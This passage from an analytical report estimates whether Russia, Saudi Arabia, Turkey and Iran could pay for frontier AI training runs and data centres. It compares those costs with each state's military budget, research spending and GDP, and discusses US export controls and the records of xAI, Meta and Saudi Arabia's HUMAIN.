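Turkey might find that money by meeting NATO's new spending targets. In June 2025 the members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core military spending and the rest for wider security purposes such as protecting infrastructure. SIPRI's figures imply a Turkish GDP of about $1.6 trillion, so reaching 3.5 per cent would raise military spending from $30 billion to $55 billion a year, and the wider category would add as much as $24 billion.

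NATO has said little about what belongs in the wider category. SIPRI warns of "creative accounting" and mentions Italy's reported attempt to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily. Including a national data centre would be at least as easy to justify. But the target is only a promise to Turkey's allies, and Turkey would still have to raise the money through taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

Turkey can buy dollars on an open currency market and regularly borrows them by selling bonds to foreign investors, though it pays higher interest than Saudi Arabia. It imports most of its energy, so it has to earn or borrow dollars for fuel before it can buy chips. A rise in oil prices, which helps Russia, makes this harder. The central bank's total reserves overstate what Turkey could spend, because they include gold and foreign currency that commercial banks have deposited there.

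Turkey's sovereign wealth fund would be of little help in paying for a training run. The government built it from existing state assets, such as stakes in banks and Turkish Airlines, and it lacks the large oil savings of the Saudi fund. The government could borrow against those stakes or sell some, but foreign buyers would want a low price while inflation is high.

In December 2020 the United States barred new export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles. A government that planned to buy American chips with military money would therefore be safer buying them through a civilian body.

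### Iran

Iran's official military budget rose in rials in 2025, but prices rose by 42 per cent, so it fell in real terms for the second year running. Even the highest-priority programmes barely grew in the official budget after inflation. Funding rose by 50 per cent for the state aircraft and drone maker HESA and by 44 per cent for the main producer of ballistic missiles, or by about 6 per cent and 1 per cent in real terms.

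Iran's oil money outside the budget may be important for an AI project, even though its size is unknown, because foreign buyers pay for the oil in foreign currency. The official budget is in rials, which few sellers abroad would accept. If Iran wanted to buy chips secretly, it would probably use this oil money, leaving less for missiles and drones, which it has urgent reasons to replace.

Iran fought a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, and Israel and the United States launched another war against it in early 2026. SIPRI's 2025 figure of $7.4 billion covers the first war but not the second, which makes it less useful as a guide to what Iran can spend now. Since the second war began, the government has had to repair damage and rearm with an already troubled economy. The higher oil price helps only to the extent that Iran can still produce, ship and get paid for its oil. Iran's finances for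 2026 are the most uncertain of the four states'.

Iran also cannot freely use all the money it owns. Sanctions cut most of its banks off from the dollar system and leave export earnings stuck in foreign accounts. In 2023, for example, about $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar under an agreement that allowed Iran to spend it only on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine, which ruled out using it for a data centre. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials agreed to withhold the money.

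Iran also has a sovereign wealth fund, the National Development Fund, which receives a share of oil and gas revenue. The government has repeatedly borrowed from it to cover budget deficits, so some of the fund's assets are debts the state owes itself. Iran could not easily borrow abroad instead, because few banks will risk American penalties to lend to it. The government can borrow at home, but with inflation at 42 per cent, lenders lose money unless the interest rate is very high. Printing rials would raise prices further.

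### What the governments have budgeted for AI

The Russian state's own AI programme is tiny compared with its military budget. RIA Novosti's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026) gives the amounts in the draft budget for the federal project "Artificial Intelligence":

| Year | Roubles | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8.7 billion | $106 million |
| 2028 | 12.9 billion | $157 million |
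| 2029 | 13.6 billion | $166 million |

Russia plans to spend nearly 2,000 times as much on defence in 2027 as on its federal AI project. In November, Vedomosti's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reported that the authorities may increase the project's budget by 60 per cent. If this applied to all three years, the total would rise from about $430 million to $690 million. Vedomosti describes the priority as getting Russian models into use across the economy, which is a different aim from training a model that competes with the world's best.

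A wider programme for data and digital government has a much larger budget of over 470 billion roubles (about $5.7 billion) for 2027 to 2029, according to Prime's *На нацпроект по цифровой трансформации выделят более 470 миллиардов рублей* (2026), but this covers the digital transformation of the whole state. Neither figure includes the armed forces' secret spending on AI or what the state-controlled bank Sberbank spends on its own language model, GigaChat. Russia's total spending on AI is therefore higher than the federal project's budget, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

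Saudi Arabia pays for much of its AI effort through the Public Investment Fund and its companies, so the state budget shows only part of it. In Turkey, public money for AI passes through the research council Tübitak, several ministries and the defence industry. In Iran, universities, the vice-presidency for science and the armed forces share it. A single budget line in either country would leave out much of the spending, and military projects would be the hardest to count.

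## The costs as shares of the budgets, 2024 to 2027

A $1 billion training run would have cost Russia 0.5 per cent of its 2025 military expenditure, Saudi Arabia 1.2 per cent, Turkey 3.3 per cent and Iran 14 per cent. A one-gigawatt campus at $38 billion would have cost them 20, 46, 127 and 514 per cent respectively. Turkey, which spent $30.0 billion, could have paid for the run by delaying a few weapons programmes, but the campus would have cost more than its entire military budget for the year.

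### Three costs against three budgets

The first table shows the estimated costs as shares of military expenditure. SIPRI has no totals yet for 2026 and 2027, so the figures for those years extend each state's 2025 rate of change, adjusted for inflation. This gives 2027 spending of $213 billion for Russia, $86 billion for Saudi Arabia, $34 billion for Turkey and $6.6 billion for Iran. Russia's own plans imply about $235 billion for 2027, which would lower its shares for that year by about a tenth. The Iranian figures leave out the oil money that pays for some weapons, so Iran's true shares are lower.

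| Share of military expenditure | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, 2024 ($0.2–0.75 billion) | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.9% | 0.7–2.7% | 2.6–9.6% |
| Final run, 2025 ($0.5–1.2 billion) | 0.3–0.6% | 0.6–1.4% | 1.7–4.0% | 6.8–16% |
| Final run, 2026 ($0.6–2.9 billion) | 0.3–1.4% | 0.7–3.4% | 1.9–9.0% | 8.6–42% |
| Final run, 2027 ($1.7–6 billion) | 0.8–2.8% | 2.0–7.0% | 4.9–17% | 26–91% |
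| Development, 2024 ($2–8 billion) | 1.1–4.5% | 2.4–9.8% | 7.1–29% | 26–102% |
| Development, 2025 ($5.5–19 billion) | 2.9–10% | 6.6–23% | 18–63% | 74–257% |
| Development, 2026 ($19–50 billion) | 9.4–25% | 23–59% | 59–155% | 272–716% |
| Development, 2027 ($47–150 billion) | 22–70% | 55–175% | 136–435% | 713–2,275% |
| One-gigawatt campus, 2024 ($38 billion) | 21% | 46% | 136% | 485% |
| One-gigawatt campus, 2025 ($38 billion) | 20% | 46% | 127% | 514% |
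| One-gigawatt campus, 2026 ($38 billion) | 19% | 45% | 118% | 544% |
| One-gigawatt campus, 2027 ($38 billion) | 18% | 44% | 110% | 576% |

Until 2026, a final training run costs less than a tenth of every state's military expenditure except Iran's. Development costs have risen much more. Turkey could have matched Anthropic's development spending with 7 per cent of its military budget in 2024, but would have needed 59 per cent in 2026.

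Research budgets are smaller than military ones, so the costs are larger shares of them. The next table divides the costs by total national research spending (GERD), taken as $20 billion for Russia, $6 billion for Saudi Arabia, $16 billion for Turkey and $2.8 billion for Iran. It holds these amounts constant because research spending changes slowly compared with the cost of AI.

| Share of GERD | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
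|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, 2024 | 1.0–3.8% | 3.3–12% | 1.3–4.7% | 7.1–27% |
| Final run, 2025 | 2.5–6.0% | 8.3–20% | 3.1–7.5% | 18–43% |
| Final run, 2026 | 3.0–15% | 10–48% | 3.8–18% | 21–104% |
| Final run, 2027 | 8.5–30% | 28–100% | 11–38% | 61–214% |
| Development, 2024 | 10–40% | 33–133% | 13–50% | 71–286% |
| Development, 2025 | 28–95% | 91–315% | 34–119% | 196–679% |
| Development, 2026 | 95–250% | 315–829% | 119–313% | 679–1,786% |
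| Development, 2027 | 235–750% | 779–2,488% | 294–938% | 1,679–5,357% |
| One-gigawatt campus, any year | 190% | 630% | 238% | 1,357% |

Saudi Arabia looks stronger than Turkey in the first table but weaker in this one, because it has more money and does less research. Matching even Anthropic's development spending in 2026 would cost over three times what the kingdom spends on research, so most of the money and many of the people would have to come from elsewhere.

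The last table uses each state's GDP, calculated by dividing SIPRI's figure for its military expenditure in dollars by SIPRI's figure for that expenditure as a share of GDP. For Russia, $190 billion / 0.075 is about $2,530 billion. The same calculation gives about $1,280 billion for Saudi Arabia, $1,580 billion for Turkey and $350 billion for Iran. The table uses these 2025 figures for all four years.

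| Share of GDP | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, 2024 | 0.01–0.03% | 0.02–0.06% | 0.01–0.05% | 0.06–0.21% |
| Final run, 2025 | 0.02–0.05% | 0.04–0.09% | 0.03–0.08% | 0.14–0.34% |
| Final run, 2026 | 0.02–0.11% | 0.05–0.23% | 0.04–0.18% | 0.17–0.82% |
| Final run, 2027 | 0.07–0.24% | 0.13–0.47% | 0.11–0.38% | 0.48–1.7% |
| Development, 2024 | 0.08–0.32% | 0.16–0.63% | 0.13–0.51% | 0.57–2.3% |
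| Development, 2025 | 0.22–0.75% | 0.43–1.5% | 0.35–1.2% | 1.6–5.4% |
| Development, 2026 | 0.75–2.0% | 1.5–3.9% | 1.2–3.2% | 5.4–14% |
| Development, 2027 | 1.9–5.9% | 3.7–12% | 3.0–9.5% | 13–43% |
| One-gigawatt campus, any year | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 11% |

A government can spend only what it taxes or borrows, so these percentages are more significant than they look. They are most useful for comparing the cost of a training run with that of large state programmes.

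### Which cost a state would face

A state that already knew how to train a leading model and could rent the chips for a few months would pay only for the final run. None of the four states is in that position. A state that has to work out the methods itself must also pay for development, and one that cannot rent chips must also cover the capital cost.

Adding the development and capital costs together would be wrong, because the development figures are based mostly on the rent OpenAI and Anthropic pay, which already includes the wear on the machines. A state that bought a campus would not pay that rent.

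Spreading the purchase over the life of the equipment greatly lowers the capital shares. At $8.5 billion a year, the one-gigawatt campus would take 4.5 per cent of Russia's 2025 military expenditure, 10 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, 28 per cent of Turkey's and 115 per cent of Iran's. The yearly figure is a suitable measure for Saudi Arabia, which can borrow in dollars and spread the payments, but Iran would have to pay most of the $38 billion before the equipment arrived.

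The constant price of the campus also doesn't show how quickly a gigawatt is losing importance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later, and it expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. A one-gigawatt campus would have exceeded OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2024, but it would be about a twelfth of the total if the company reaches 12 gigawatts. Newer chips partly offset this, because the same $38 billion buys more computing each year, but OpenAI benefits from them too.

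#### Taking out the customers

Comparisons between AI companies and state budgets often use a company's total spending, which overstates the cost of AI development. OpenAI's total of $34 billion for 2025 equals 18 per cent of Russia's military expenditure, 41 per cent of Saudi Arabia's and 113 per cent of Turkey's. Counting only research and development lowers the shares to 10, 23 and 63 per cent. The development rows above also count only research and development.

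Fleet costs need a similar correction, because about half of OpenAI's computing served customers. Matching its computers at the end of 2025 would have cost about $56 billion with newer chips, or 187 per cent of Turkey's military expenditure. A state without customers could have managed with half the fleet, at 93 per cent of that expenditure. The correction matters for Saudi Arabia and Russia, where it can reduce a very large programme to a large one. It makes much less difference for Turkey and no useful difference for Iran.

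### How soon rising costs outrun a budget

Suppose a cost C grows by a factor g_C each year and a budget B by a factor g_B, and that the state will spend at most a share s of the budget. After t years the cost is C × g_C^t and the state's limit is s × B × g_B^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the cost passes the limit:

t = ln(sB/C) / ln(g_C/g_B)

For a final run, take Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025 and growth of 3.5 times a year. Turkey's budget was $30.0 billion and grew 7.2 per cent. At a 10 per cent share:

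t = ln(3.0/0.5) / ln(3.5/1.072) = 1.79 / 1.18 = 1.5 years

The largest run would therefore cost more than a tenth of Turkey's military expenditure from about January 2027. For Russia, with $190 billion growing at 5.9 per cent:

t = ln(19/0.5) / ln(3.5/1.059) = 3.64 / 1.20 = 3.0 years

This gives the middle of 2028. Russia's budget is more than six times Turkey's, but that gives Russia only another year and a half. Turkey would gain only about seven months if it were willing to spend 20 per cent of its budget instead of 10.

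Development costs passed these limits earlier. Anthropic spent $5.5 billion on development in 2025, already more than a tenth of Turkey's military expenditure. If that spending grew fourfold a year from the middle of 2025, the rate You estimates for Anthropic's computing bill, it would have passed a tenth of Russia's military expenditure in the spring or early summer of 2026. OpenAI spent $19 billion on development in 2025, exactly a tenth of Russia's military expenditure.

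### Why the growth may slow

The formula assumes steady growth, but nobody can keep tripling spending for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. They can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. If they started at 20 per cent and grew a third faster than everyone else, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total AI computing.

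Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then tripled every year, it would be $9 trillion in 2029. The large cloud companies pay for most of it, and Epoch AI found in June 2026 that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow the rest, but lenders will want to see profits. Their capital spending has grown about 70 per cent a year, which is a more plausible long-run pace for the leading developers than 200 or 300 per cent.

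With slower growth, the largest run would take much longer to reach a tenth of each state's military expenditure:

| Yearly growth in the cost of the largest run | Turkey | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (recent trend) | January 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 2.4 times (trend from 2016 to 2023) | autumn 2027 | end of 2029 |
| 1.7 times (growth of cloud companies' capital spending) | mid-2029 | early 2033 |

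OpenAI's own plans suggest slower growth than the tripling behind the $150 billion estimate for development in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growth of 2.5 times a year. OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s finances ahead of their IPOs* relays a forecast that OpenAI will spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028. If it spends about $32 billion in 2026, that spending would roughly double each year. This forecast predates the latest funding rounds, and OpenAI has since raised its plans. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares what the company told investors in February and July.

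| Growth from 2026 | Cost in 2027 | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $150 billion | 70% | 175% | 435% | 2,275% |
| 2.5 times | $125 billion | 59% | 146% | 363% | 1,896% |
| 2 times | $100 billion | 47% | 117% | 290% | 1,517% |
| 1.7 times | $85 billion | 40% | 99% | 247% | 1,289% |

The percentages are again shares of military expenditure. Growth of 1.7 times would nearly halve the figures, but matching OpenAI would still cost 40 per cent of Russia's military expenditure, almost all of Saudi Arabia's, and far more than Turkey's or Iran's. The low estimate is likely to fall less. Growth of 1.7 times would put the cost of Anthropic's development at $32 billion in 2027, and contracts the company has already signed for the year from October 2026 make a cost of at least that much likely. The limits to growth therefore matter more for a state planning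 for 2030 than for one planning for next year.

### What states have paid for before

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The Apollo programme cost between $19 billion and $25 billion, depending on what the count includes, and also took around 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year.

The same share of GDP would give Russia $10 billion a year, Turkey $6.3 billion, Saudi Arabia $5.1 billion and Iran $1.4 billion. The Russian, Turkish and Saudi amounts would each have more than covered the largest final run of 2025 or 2026. Russia and Turkey could also have matched Anthropic's development spending in 2025, and Saudi Arabia would have come close. In 2026, an Apollo-scale effort by any of the four would fall short of a single year's development spending at either leading company.

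South Korea's KF-21 fighter is a better guide to what a mid-sized state pays for a prestigious military technology. Its development budget was about 8 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) over about ten years. That is $0.6 billion a year, or about 1.3 per cent of South Korea's present military expenditure and 0.03 per cent of its GDP. The aircraft uses American-designed engines, so South Korea did not have to design the hardest component. The KF-21 is one of the most ambitious weapons programmes of a rich mid-sized state, and its development cost about as much per year as the Grok 4 run and about a ninth of what Anthropic spent on development in 2025.

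These programmes show that governments will pay large sums for a technology they consider vital, even when they are unsure of success. They are weaker evidence that a state would keep paying for frontier AI. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a fixed goal, and spending could fall once engineers had solved the main problems. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, several years before the first landing. A state trying to keep up with the leading AI developers would have to pay several times more each year, with no end date.

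The United States also spent most of the money at home, in its own currency, on factories and engineers it already had or could build up, whereas Turkey would have to spend most of its budget abroad on chips. The famous examples are mostly successes. States have abandoned many costly programmes that few people now remember, so a list of successes makes governments look more persistent than they are.

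### Who pays in the following year

Customers pay for much of the leading developers' next models. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026 and had $33.2 billion in revenue, according to Sacra. Its operating loss for the period was $1.3 billion. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, its revenue had covered less than half of its expenses.

Investors also put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single funding round in May 2026, more than twice what Turkey spends on its armed forces in a year. At the end of September, the company had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI depends more heavily on investors. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company is still far from profitable, and Stan puts its projected cash burn at $278 billion.

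Anthropic can also borrow against computers it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments repaying the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

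Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 per cent interest. The $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 per cent, partly because its holders are last in line for repayment. Investors still lent that money, relying only on Anthropic's prospects and the resale value of the chips. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading developers.

Matching Anthropic's development spending would cost a state $19 billion in 2026 and $47 billion in 2027. The $66 billion total is about equal to Turkey's projected military expenditure for those two years. A closed state programme has no sales or shareholders to bring in money, so the state would recover none of this spending. It could borrow, but it would have to repay the lenders out of taxes, and after two years it would need still more money to keep up.

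Tax revenue, however, is steadier than AI companies' sales, which can fall short of expectations. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47 per cent in the third. Williams (2026) warns in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup its spending commitments. But Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) shows that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. If demand collapsed, the leading companies would have to cut back, chips would become cheaper, and a state with a steady budget could partly catch up, though no state can plan on this.

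#### Security instead of profit

Governments generally don't expect military spending to make a profit. In 2025 the United States allocated $23.8 billion to two classes of submarine, more than OpenAI spent on research and development. Mid-sized states can also find large sums quickly. SIPRI reports that Spain raised its military spending by 50 per cent in 2025, to $40.2 billion, and assigned $11.8 billion to a new industrial and technological plan for defence. The plan's allocation for that year was twice Anthropic's development cost.

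The security argument is a good answer to the complaint that a state model would earn nothing. If a government believed that its survival depended on having one, 10 per cent of the military budget would be a low limit. But Spain can hold its military spending at the new level and still have the equipment it bought. A state that matched the leaders' AI spending and then held its own flat while they tripled theirs every year would be spending a ninth as much as they were after two years. Security can justify spending a high share of the budget, but not a share that grows severalfold every year.

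A state could also open its model to paying users, but it would then need more chips to serve them and would compete with better-known products. Developers that trail the leaders have earned little so far. Epoch AI records that MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in half a year. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

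Renting out computers may be easier than selling a model. If a state rented out half of a one-gigawatt campus for 80 per cent of the time, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, it would take in about $6.6 billion a year. That is over three-quarters of the $8.5 billion the campus costs, before the expense of finding and supporting tenants. The state would have only half the machines for its own work and would depend on rents staying high. Saudi Arabia could plausibly attract foreign tenants on this scale. Russia and Iran could not while sanctions last, so they would have to pay nearly the whole cost themselves.

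## What money has bought newcomers that could get chips

For money to close the gap with the leading developers, four things have to be true:

1. Delivery: the state receives working chips in the quantity it needs.
2. Hiring: its money attracts people who know how to use them.
3. Result: the chips and the people together produce a leading model.
4. Timing: the model is ready before the leaders have moved on.

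A state with an 80 per cent chance of getting each of these four things right would succeed at all of them 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). This slightly underestimates the odds because it treats the four as independent, when good engineers also improve the result and the timing. "Leading" here refers to ability, not to the size of the training run.

### Permission, price and delivery

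A buyer needs legal permission, a seller whose price it can pay, and then chips running in a building with power. Announcements about AI in the Gulf often don't distinguish between the three.

Permission for the best chips comes from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sorts countries into groups, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists them. Advanced AI chips need a licence if they are going to a country restricted on grounds of national security (group D:1), missile technology (D:4) or an arms embargo (D:5). For the four states, the position in December 2026 is:

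| State | Licence for advanced US chips | Further obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Required; under arms embargo | Western sanctions on trade and payments |
| Iran | Required; under arms embargo | Comprehensive US Treasury embargo |
| Saudi Arabia | Required; Washington has granted some | Security and reporting conditions |
| Turkey | Not required | US ban since 2020 on licences for the defence procurement agency |

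Russian and Iranian companies can't escape the rule by moving abroad. BIS also requires a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company operates, and has done so since November 2023 (BIS 2026). Until recently, the rules didn't cover renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires data centres to get a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to such companies. A Russian developer could therefore no longer rent a large cluster in, say, Turkey without US approval, though smuggling remains possible.

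Turkey's freedom to buy chips is less secure than it appears in the table. In January 2025 the United States introduced a worldwide licence requirement, and four months later BIS said it would not enforce the requirement. The November 2026 rule returned to licensing by country group but extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Turkey trades heavily with Russia, so BIS could raise the same objection to Turkey at short notice.

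In Saudi Arabia, there has been a large gap between permission to buy chips and their delivery. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized HUMAIN, the state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A chip of that generation does about two and a half times as much work as an H100, so the permit covered about 88,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. The same month, HUMAIN announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some in America, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

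Ten months later, HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation, Ismail (2026) reports in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. That is enough for fewer than 500 chips at the power per chip in HUMAIN's later plans. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that HUMAIN was also already serving customers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, with up to 250 megawatts more due from 2027.

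Buildings and power explain much of the delay. By September, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), construction had begun on only the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. In October HUMAIN was still looking for a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). That is $10 billion per gigawatt before any chips, not far below Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for the United States, so the kingdom would save little on construction.

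#### One order against the world's output

The world makes enough chips to supply one more buyer. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, which implies sales of around 13 million in 2025. A one-gigawatt campus of 1.2 million H100-equivalents would have taken about 9 per cent of those sales. If the total triples again in 2026, the same campus would take 3 per cent of that year's sales.

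Google's chips alone could nearly supply two such campuses a quarter, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that the computing power of Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But these chips go to Google and its customers under contracts signed long before. Even a newcomer whose order is small relative to the market can wait a long time. When Musk was equipping xAI in 2024, he had Nvidia send it thousands of chips reserved for Tesla, his car company, but a finance ministry has no other company's order to redirect.

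Chip deliveries to Turkey and Saudi Arabia depend mostly on money, construction and American goodwill. Russia and Iran lack a willing seller, so everything below applies to them only if we assume they find one.

### xAI, the strongest case for money

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The company started with no model, customers or data centre. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which immediately ranked first in a popular ranking where users vote between anonymous answers. Grok 4 led other public rankings that July, although testers, as described above, did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

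Investors and lenders supplied the money. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it debt), and $20 billion in January 2026. The total, roughly $42 billion, is more than Turkey spends on its armed forces in a year.

xAI got its chips unusually fast. It had its first 100,000 H100s running in Memphis about four months after work began on the site, using gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. It then scaled up its training runs faster than any other developer is known to have done. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, fifteen times as much as Grok 2 six months earlier. By the end of 2025, xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents.

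So xAI met all four conditions, for a while. But it was a poor model for a state in one respect, because money alone had not assembled its team. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, and the eleven people who started xAI with him came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. Several had worked on the best-known models and methods of the preceding decade. They could also borrow engineers from Tesla and SpaceX who were used to building large plants quickly. Money kept the team supplied, but Musk's name and a share of the company did much to attract it.

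xAI found it harder to stay at the top than to get there. About half of its founding team had left by February 2026, when SpaceX took over the company. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre. This may have been simply good business, since xAI was moving its own work to the newer and larger Colossus 2 and Anthropic badly needed computing, even on older chips. But a developer that believed its next model would beat Anthropic's would be unlikely to want Anthropic to have that much computing, and SpaceX later leased out more. Whatever the motive, xAI had computing that Anthropic could use at least as well.

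Inflection AI started in a similar way, but its effort ended much sooner. A co-founder of DeepMind helped to set it up in 2022, and the following year it raised $1.3 billion and bought one of the largest clusters of its time. Its second model took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about half as many as GPT-4. The model was good, but few people used it, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff. Inflection had obtained the chips, hired the people and come very close to a frontier model, but it lacked the money for the next round.

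### Meta, which had more of everything

Meta's example suggests that money is not enough. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented and more than three times xAI's fleet. Meta used perhaps half of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, leaving about a million for AI research. It also had a respected laboratory more than ten years old, an enormous stock of text and images, and capital spending of around $72 billion in 2025, more than twice Turkey's military expenditure.

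In April 2025 Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family, and developers were disappointed. One of them, Maverick, reached second place on the voting site that Grok 3 had topped, but Meta had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Meta postponed the largest model, Behemoth, and never released it. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of Grok 3's. A shortage of chips cannot explain this, because Meta had far more of them than xAI.

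Meta responded in June 2025 by paying $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup to researchers and promised the unit "industry-leading levels of compute".

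In April 2026, about ten months after Wang's arrival, the unit released its first model, Muse Spark. It came close to the leading models on general tests but lagged in programming and long tasks, the work in highest demand. Epoch AI wrote a month later that Meta was still trying to catch up. Meta had not taken the lead by the end of the year.

Meta's case supports both sides of the argument. The company had fallen well behind and mostly caught up within a year by hiring, so hiring works. But it also needed one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, experienced staff already in place and some of the highest salaries ever offered to employees. It produced a good model, though others had better ones. None of the four states could start from Meta's position.

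### How long a newcomer takes

xAI reached the top of a public ranking 23 months after its founding. The largest known training run grew about 24-fold from GPT-4, the frontier model when xAI began, to Grok 4. A state that planned in 2023 to match GPT-4 would have been planning a run about a twentieth the size needed to match Grok 4.

If a state began in December 2026 and worked as fast as xAI, it would be ready around November 2028. The cost of the largest run by then depends on growth from Grok 4's $500 million:

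| Yearly growth in cost | Largest run, November 2028 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $3 billion |
| 2.4 times | $9 billion |
| 3.5 times | $32 billion |

Government procurement is rarely as fast as xAI was. The closest test is HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. Its Nvidia cloud had reached 1.1 megawatts after sixteen months, while xAI had 100,000 H100s eighteen months after its founding. HUMAIN waited six of those months for the American permit, which xAI did not need, but that delay doesn't account for the whole difference.

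### Saudi Arabia: money and licences

The kingdom has trained one model of real size. In March 2024 the oil company Saudi Aramco presented Metabrain, with 250 billion parameters and a training set of 7 trillion fragments. Processing one fragment takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the run comes to:

6 × 2.5 × 10^11 × 7 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

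This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch labels low-precision. A year after GPT-4, Aramco had therefore used about half as much computing as GPT-4, which in computing alone was surprisingly close to the frontier for an oil company.

Aramco built Metabrain for its own engineers and trained it partly on company records. Outsiders have not been able to test it, so its ability is unknown. Aramco did not follow it with a run of the next size up, and Grok 4, which was out by the summer of 2025, was 45 times larger. Metabrain is good evidence that a well-run Saudi company can complete a large training run, but hardly any evidence about whether it could build a leading model.

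Saudi Arabia now pursues its AI ambitions through HUMAIN. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Aramco contributed about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with some of its AI and digital assets, while the Public Investment Fund kept 51 per cent. In November a state infrastructure fund added loans of up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

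Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one of those loans is $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and the other is $373 million for substations and power lines that could one day supply a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks for 25 megawatts cost about $650 million, so the first loan would pay for less than half of them, while the second is a bet that customers will come if the power is ready.

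Aramco's cash and the loans total $3.3 billion. xAI had raised almost four times as much by the end of 2024, and HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. Saudi Arabia has the wealth to try to train a frontier model, as the comparison with its military budget showed, but it has not yet invested on that scale in a laboratory of its own.

#### Who gets the computing

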